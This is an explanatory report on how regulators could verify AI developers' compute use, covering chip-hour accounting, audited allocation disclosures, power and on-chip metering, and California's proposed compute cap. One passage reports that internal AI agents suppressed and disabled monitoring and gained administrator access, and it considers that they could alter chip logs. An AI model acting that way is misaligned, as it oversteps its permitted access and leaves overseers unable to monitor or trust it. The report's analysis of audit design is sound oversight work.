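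### Why chip-hours should be easier to certify

Developers have a commercial reason to know how many chip-hours they use, because each one costs money. If a developer runs 20,000 chips for 60 days at $2 per chip-hour, it uses 28.8 million chip-hours, which cost $57.6 million. If the training team's log were 20% too low, $11.5 million would be unexplained, and the finance department would probably ask about it. No comparable bill would alert the developer to an agent that had left its test environment.

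Counting chip-hours also requires less judgement. Two auditors counting the same chips over the same 60 days should get nearly the same number, whereas OpenAI needed substitute tests and a panel of experts to decide whether a model had long-range autonomy, and reasonable people could disagree with the answer.

But a correct total doesn't show what the chips were computing. A developer could report all 28.8 million chip-hours and still mislabel the training run, or argue that the rule doesn't cover it, as xAI did about its coding model.

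AI agents could make the logs less reliable. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta alleges that agents also gained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems. Neither Boone nor Bonta has accused the agents of running hidden training jobs. Still, an agent with such access might be able to change a log of chip use, so an auditor would want a copy on a system that the agents and the training team couldn't alter.

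A cap would also create pressure to distort figures that companies now use mainly to control costs. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could have forced a costly slowdown. He didn't believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. A team about to reach a compute cap would be under similar pressure, and it would find it easiest to change how a job was labeled, because the finance department would be watching the total.

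## Proposals for checking compute reports

A regulator checking a compute report needs to know whether the developer has described its training runs correctly and included all of them. In December 2026 a California legislator introduced a bill that would cap part of the largest developers' computing and have outsiders check their reports. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or soon, because computing is measurable and only a few companies have enough of it to matter. But most of the tools that could catch a developer determined to cheat don't exist yet.

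### Declared and undeclared runs

For declared runs, Baker and colleagues want inspectors to confirm that each model came from the training the developer described, and that the model, data and code comply with the rule. One way is to repeat part of the training. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors would pick a stretch between two copies, rerun it on computers they trust and check whether the result matches the later copy.

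Rerunning 1% of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would take 1,000 chips about 29 days if each chip achieved 40% of a peak 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips can produce slightly different results from the same instructions, so inspectors would have to allow for small differences. Researchers still need better ways to detect code and data designed to fool this kind of check.

Inspectors can only rerun jobs they know about. To rule out undeclared runs, they have to account for all the computing done in known data centres and establish that nobody has enough chips elsewhere to break the rule. Hidden or dispersed computing is the main gap in all the current proposals.

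Baker and colleagues drew on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to describe six sources of evidence. They considered only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which would spare most universities and small companies from inspection.

| Source of evidence | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | What each chip ran | Some chips have basic versions, but using them for verification raises unsolved problems |
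| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Engineers could add them to existing chips, but must first design the taps and the analysis |
| Power meters and other sensors, combined with reruns | Whether the declared work is genuine and adds up to the expected total | Needs new sensors and secure computers for the reruns |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | Ready, but the effect is uncertain |
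| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Simple, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence agencies | Any kind of violation | Agencies already do similar work, but outsiders can't easily check their findings |

Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one of these methods could eventually verify compliance, and that several together would make up for each other's weaknesses. If three methods each had a 60% chance of catching a violation and worked independently, a developer would escape all three only about 6% of the time. Interviews and whistleblower programmes aren't fully independent, though, because a company whose staff are determined to stay silent could defeat both. The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial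 progress.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), the most detailed recent proposal, calls for AI companies to report regularly what they use their computing for and for outside auditors to verify the reports. This is closer to financial accounting than to arms control. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that wants companies to slow the development of more capable AI. He argues that almost any limit on AI development fails if a company can do the forbidden work on computing that auditors don't see. Auditors would therefore have to check that the company uses its reported computing as claimed and that it has no other computing. Lifland rates the group's confidence in these arguments as medium.

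Larsen and Dean describe how such a disclosure would work. The company first logs every job in a database, with the number of chip-hours and the type of chip. For a research job, the entry also identifies the person responsible, the code and the data. It links to any AI agent that started the job and to any further jobs that the job started, so that an auditor could trace a long chain of automated experiments back to its origin. For customer work, the log records the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the output is later used in training.

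The company then adds up the chip-hours, which requires a common unit because its chips differ in speed. Suppose it has 100,000 H100s and 100,000 newer chips, and uses 20,000 of the newer ones for restricted research. If each newer chip counts as two H100s, the research takes up 13.3% of the company's computing. If each counts as four, it takes up 16%, which would exceed a 15% cap. Larsen and Dean would make companies publish their conversion ratios, but a regulator enforcing a cap would do better to set the ratios itself.

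Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs by purpose. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. That includes experimenting with algorithms, preparing data, training stronger models and running existing models to help with any of these. The company also estimates how much of its computing capacity was idle because chips were broken, held in reserve or not yet switched on. The result might look like this invented example from the proposal.

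| Use of computing | Share |
|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers, where the output feeds back into training | 2% |
| Serving customers otherwise | 19% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

An auditor with a compute inventory could test whether the log is complete, because

*unexplained chip-hours* = *chips* × *hours* − *logged chip-hours* − *idle chip-hours*

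Over two weeks, 100,000 chips provide 33.6 million chip-hours. If the log covers 29 million and the company estimates that 7% of the total was idle, about 2.2 million remain unexplained. At 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, those hours are enough for about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or more than 8 × 10²⁵ over a year if the same gap recurred every two weeks. The auditor would also have to test the idle estimate, perhaps against electricity readings, because a company could otherwise attribute any gap to downtime.

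Larsen and Dean suggest publishing a disclosure every two weeks that gives the shares, the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the category that the company says don't improve capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to the computing they used. A mislabelled project that used a tenth of all the computing in that category would have about a 96% chance of being included. Readers would see only the descriptions, so the auditor would have to compare them with the code.

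Larsen and Dean would start by putting the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, then move it to a company's financial reports or another channel with real liability. They expect this to make chief executives and boards investigate their own companies, for fear of signing something false. Experience with Sarbanes-Oxley gives some support to that expectation, though it also shows that executives can certify weak controls for years. Larsen and Dean acknowledge that executives could lie, or that staff could conspire without their leaders knowing.

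One proposal describes its basic scheme as too weak to verify a slowdown, but estimates that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. This figure has not been tested in a trial, and it depends on auditors and tools working as hoped against determined cheating, which they have never faced.

How much a 6% error matters depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6% of the reported research figure, a company reporting 15% might really be using 15.9%, which hardly matters. If it is 6% of all the company's computing, the true share could be 21%, two fifths more than the cap allows. For a developer with a million chips in constant use, 6% of a year's computing is about 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same audit could be accurate enough to enforce a limit on the share of computing spent on research, yet miss several training runs that each exceeded a cap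 of 10²⁶ FLOP.

### California's SB 27 and AB 1

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of computing that leading developers can use for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Developers would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The governor's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving developers but did not name them.

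Each month these developers would publish a report on their most advanced models and how they had divided their computing. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists categories similar to Larsen and Dean's: reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. It also describes the office's power to require a minimum share for reducing risks. The office would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options before using its powers. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, the office could also limit the deployment of models.

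If developers had to use a minimum share of their compute for safety work and stay under a cap on research, they would have two reasons to label a borderline project as safety. For example, if a company had to use at least 5% of its compute for safety and no more than 15% for research, moving a project that used 1% from research to safety would help it meet both requirements. Evaluators would therefore need to examine the safety category as closely as the research one.

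A percentage cap also allows more restricted research as a company acquires chips. At 15%, a developer with 100,000 chips could use 15,000 for restricted research, and if it bought another 100,000, it could use 30,000. Evaluators would have to check for overstated totals as well as understated ones, since counting chips that were broken or belonged to someone else would raise the permitted amount of research. In the emissions reports, by contrast, companies mostly gained from making their totals look small.

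Supporters accept that SB 27 is a drastic measure. In *RTFB*, a commentary on the bills, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses it as a way to slow progress in AI capabilities and describes provisions that could lead to outright limits on those capabilities. A year earlier, Mowshowitz would not have endorsed such a bill, fearing that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. Some employees of AI companies have also welcomed it. A prominent commentator known as Roon had mixed feelings because one of the bill's measures is a fraction of compute.

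The bill's penalties would have to be far larger than SB 53's to deter a developer that stood to gain hundreds of millions of dollars, especially if evaluators often missed violations.

The legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, and legislators could change the bill a great deal. New Californian laws usually take effect the following January, so one passed in 2027 would apply from 2028. An urgency clause could bring this forward, but it needs a two-thirds vote (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Even by 2028, evaluators would probably have to rely on company logs, invoices and interviews, because new kinds of chip would not be ready.

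California has begun to regulate the auditors it would need. According to Moses, SB 813 creates a voluntary group of government-approved auditors, with criteria for choosing them due by May 2027, and AB 1405 will require anyone who audits AI to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Gujarat's experience suggests that California should also decide who chooses and pays the auditors, and who checks their work.

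Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a companion bill on the same day, AB 1 (the ASSURE Act), which would place outside evaluators inside the largest AI companies. It would also extend the state's rules to more companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). According to Mowshowitz, it would lower SB 53's threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP and strengthen enforcement. An evaluator who works in the building every week might hear about a training run missing from the logs, and the company couldn't easily prepare for the visit. But an evaluator who spends years among the same engineers may become reluctant to accuse them.

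### What existing records and meters can show

Much of the information needed for a complete compute inventory already exists, though no regulator has such an inventory. Chip makers have records of what they sold, cloud companies of what they rented out, and developers of what they bought. An inspector could compare these records and then visit a random sample of racks. This would work best for a company that bought its chips openly and houses them in large data centres, and worst where buyers had lied to the manufacturer, as happens in the trade in diverted chips.

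Cloud providers are the obvious third-party reporters because their systems already record the type of chip, the chip-hours, the network connections and the power used. Ansari describes a proposal in which the provider would use these records to keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and alert the regulator when the total reached set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours at 40% of peak speed but 46 million at 60%, so a cautious regulator would base its warnings on the lower figure.

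Each cloud provider sees only its own customers, so the regulator would have to combine the providers' records. President Biden's executive order on AI had started to use cloud companies as a source of reports by requiring them to verify the identity of foreign customers. The order showed that governments can ask for such reports, but President Trump revoked it before anyone had learned how accurate they would be if customers tried to mislead the provider.

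Chip-hours alone don't show whether a customer was training a model, but patterns in power and network use can help identify training. In tests on data from a computing centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. The centre's users were not trying to disguise their workloads, and Ansari found no systematic test against people who were. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are fairly hopeful that cloud providers could detect workloads that a developer had altered to avoid regulation.

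When violations are rare, many of the warnings from software with 95% accuracy will be wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 large jobs are training runs and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It would flag about 48 of the training runs and about 48 of the other 950 jobs. Half of its warnings would be wrong, so an auditor could use them to decide which jobs to investigate but not to prove a violation.

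Electricity offers a rough independent estimate of training compute, using a version of the hardware formula:

*C* = (*E* / *P*) × 3,600 × *H* × *U*

Here *E* is the electricity used, in kilowatt-hours, and *P* is the power each chip draws, in kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. Dividing *E* by *P* gives chip-hours, and multiplying by 3,600 converts these to chip-seconds. As before, *H* is the chip's peak speed and *U* is the share of that speed achieved.

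Suppose a data centre used 100 million kilowatt-hours over 90 days and each chip accounted for 1.4 kilowatts, which makes about 71 million chip-hours. If each chip had a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and spent all that time on one training run, the run would have used about 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Utilisation could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%, so the true figure might be between 5 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A regulator couldn't tell from the electricity bill whether the developer had respected a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, but would have good reason to question a developer that reported only 10²⁵ FLOP for all the computing there.

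Checking electricity use needs little new equipment because power companies already meter large sites. It is good at showing that a supposedly idle data centre is busy, but it can't easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published estimate of how often it would raise a false alarm. Scale may help, since the data centre in the example would use about 300 times as much electricity per day as training BLOOM, an open language model, which used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day.

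Counting operations on the chip itself would remove most of this guesswork. The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari considers them suitable for cooperative companies in the near term but weak against anyone determined to cheat. One alternative is to put about 10,000 small security circuits across each chip, each of which would use up part of an allowance as the chip worked. Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would add at most 0.5% to the H100's 80 billion. Another proposal is to seal a separate processor in a case with the AI chip to monitor everything going in and out. Engineers don't yet know how much that would slow the chip down.

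Neither design has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such metering, and another four years to make it widespread. If they started in January 2027, most chips would have it between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves a trace, as it does with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. A regulator could then treat a broken seal like a missing reading under the Acid Rain Program and assume that the chip had been training at full speed.

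### Trade secrets, cost and disputed categories

Developers have good reason to worry about auditors seeing Larsen and Dean's log, because it contains a company's code, its training data and some of its customers' conversations, all of which would be very valuable to a competitor. Only the totals and a few project descriptions need to become public, and Lifland considers publication desirable but less important than verification. Auditors could examine the records on the company's own premises. Baker and colleagues would go further and have secure devices analyse sensitive data, so that inspectors see only the results.

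Privacy also limits the audit. Some customers have agreements under which the AI company keeps no record of their conversations, and Larsen and Dean would exempt these conversations from the log. The auditor would still know the account, the model and the amount of text. That should be enough to confirm that an outside customer used the computing, but not always enough to determine what the customer used it for.

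Focal News reports that the cost of independent evaluation under SB 27 is still uncertain. It would probably be small compared with the cost of computing. At $2 per chip-hour, a developer running 100,000 chips all year spends about $1.75 billion, so a $20 million audit would add just over 1%. Smaller developers would find an audit harder to afford, which is a reason to limit the requirement to the very largest, as the senator intends.

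If a cap delayed useful technology, the harm to society could be much greater than the expense of the audits. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warns that slowing AI could mean forgoing economic growth and new cures for diseases. It favours a conditional limit, which would apply only once AI systems had automated enough research to pose severe risks. Companies would then have incentives to move computing to other uses, such as serving customers and developing new applications. This would preserve some of the benefits, because a hospital could still use existing models. A conditional limit also needs a reliable test of whether the condition has been met, and developers would have the same incentive to make it appear unmet as to understate their research.

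Disputes over categories will be harder to resolve than disputes over money. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn that unclear accounting rules create loopholes, and they also want rules that don't discourage companies from managing risks. Larsen and Dean's definition is strict about loopholes but may discourage risk management, because safety research that also improved a model's abilities would use up the company's allowance. Larsen and Dean reply that the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't make its models much more capable through work outside the capped category.

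A regulator could reduce the harm from disagreements by asking companies to report doubtful jobs separately. If a company spends 12% of its computing on clear capabilities research and another 8% on projects that evaluators can't agree about, its true share of capabilities research lies between 12% and 20%. Under a 15% cap, the regulator could require the company to get some of the doubtful projects approved in advance or scale them back. Honest companies would lose some flexibility, but they would no longer have to guess how an evaluator might later classify their work.

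### Developers abroad and more efficient training

A Californian law has little power over a developer in China. If the state slowed only five American companies, foreign competitors could catch up, and the American companies would have a strong argument for repealing the law. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that domestic limits are still valuable, but recommends replacing them with international ones as early as possible.

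Verifying compliance with an international treaty would be harder than auditing companies domestically. A Californian auditor can expect the courts to back a demand for records, while an international inspector might face a government that is helping the developer to cheat. Ansari points out that the tools a treaty would need most, such as metering built into chips, are also the least developed. They would be easiest to introduce while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, but that concentration may end before the tools are ready. Domestic audits could at least show which methods work before governments have to rely on them to verify a rival's compliance.

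Better algorithms are a problem even if every country takes part, because they let developers build an equally capable model with less compute. Lifland sees this as an argument for limiting research computing and not only the size of training runs. If companies could experiment freely while large runs were paused, they would accumulate unused improvements. Progress might then jump when the runs resumed, and other countries could steal the improvements before then. A cap on research computing would slow the experiments that lead to better algorithms, though a company could still make progress by choosing its experiments more carefully.

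More efficient training also makes violations harder to detect. A 90-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only about 320 H100s, a hundredth as many as a 10²⁶ FLOP run of the same length. That is far fewer than the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues had in mind when they assessed their methods. If a few hundred chips became enough to train a dangerous model, inspectors would have to monitor far more organisations, and many of the signs they rely on, such as a data centre's power use, would be too faint to help.
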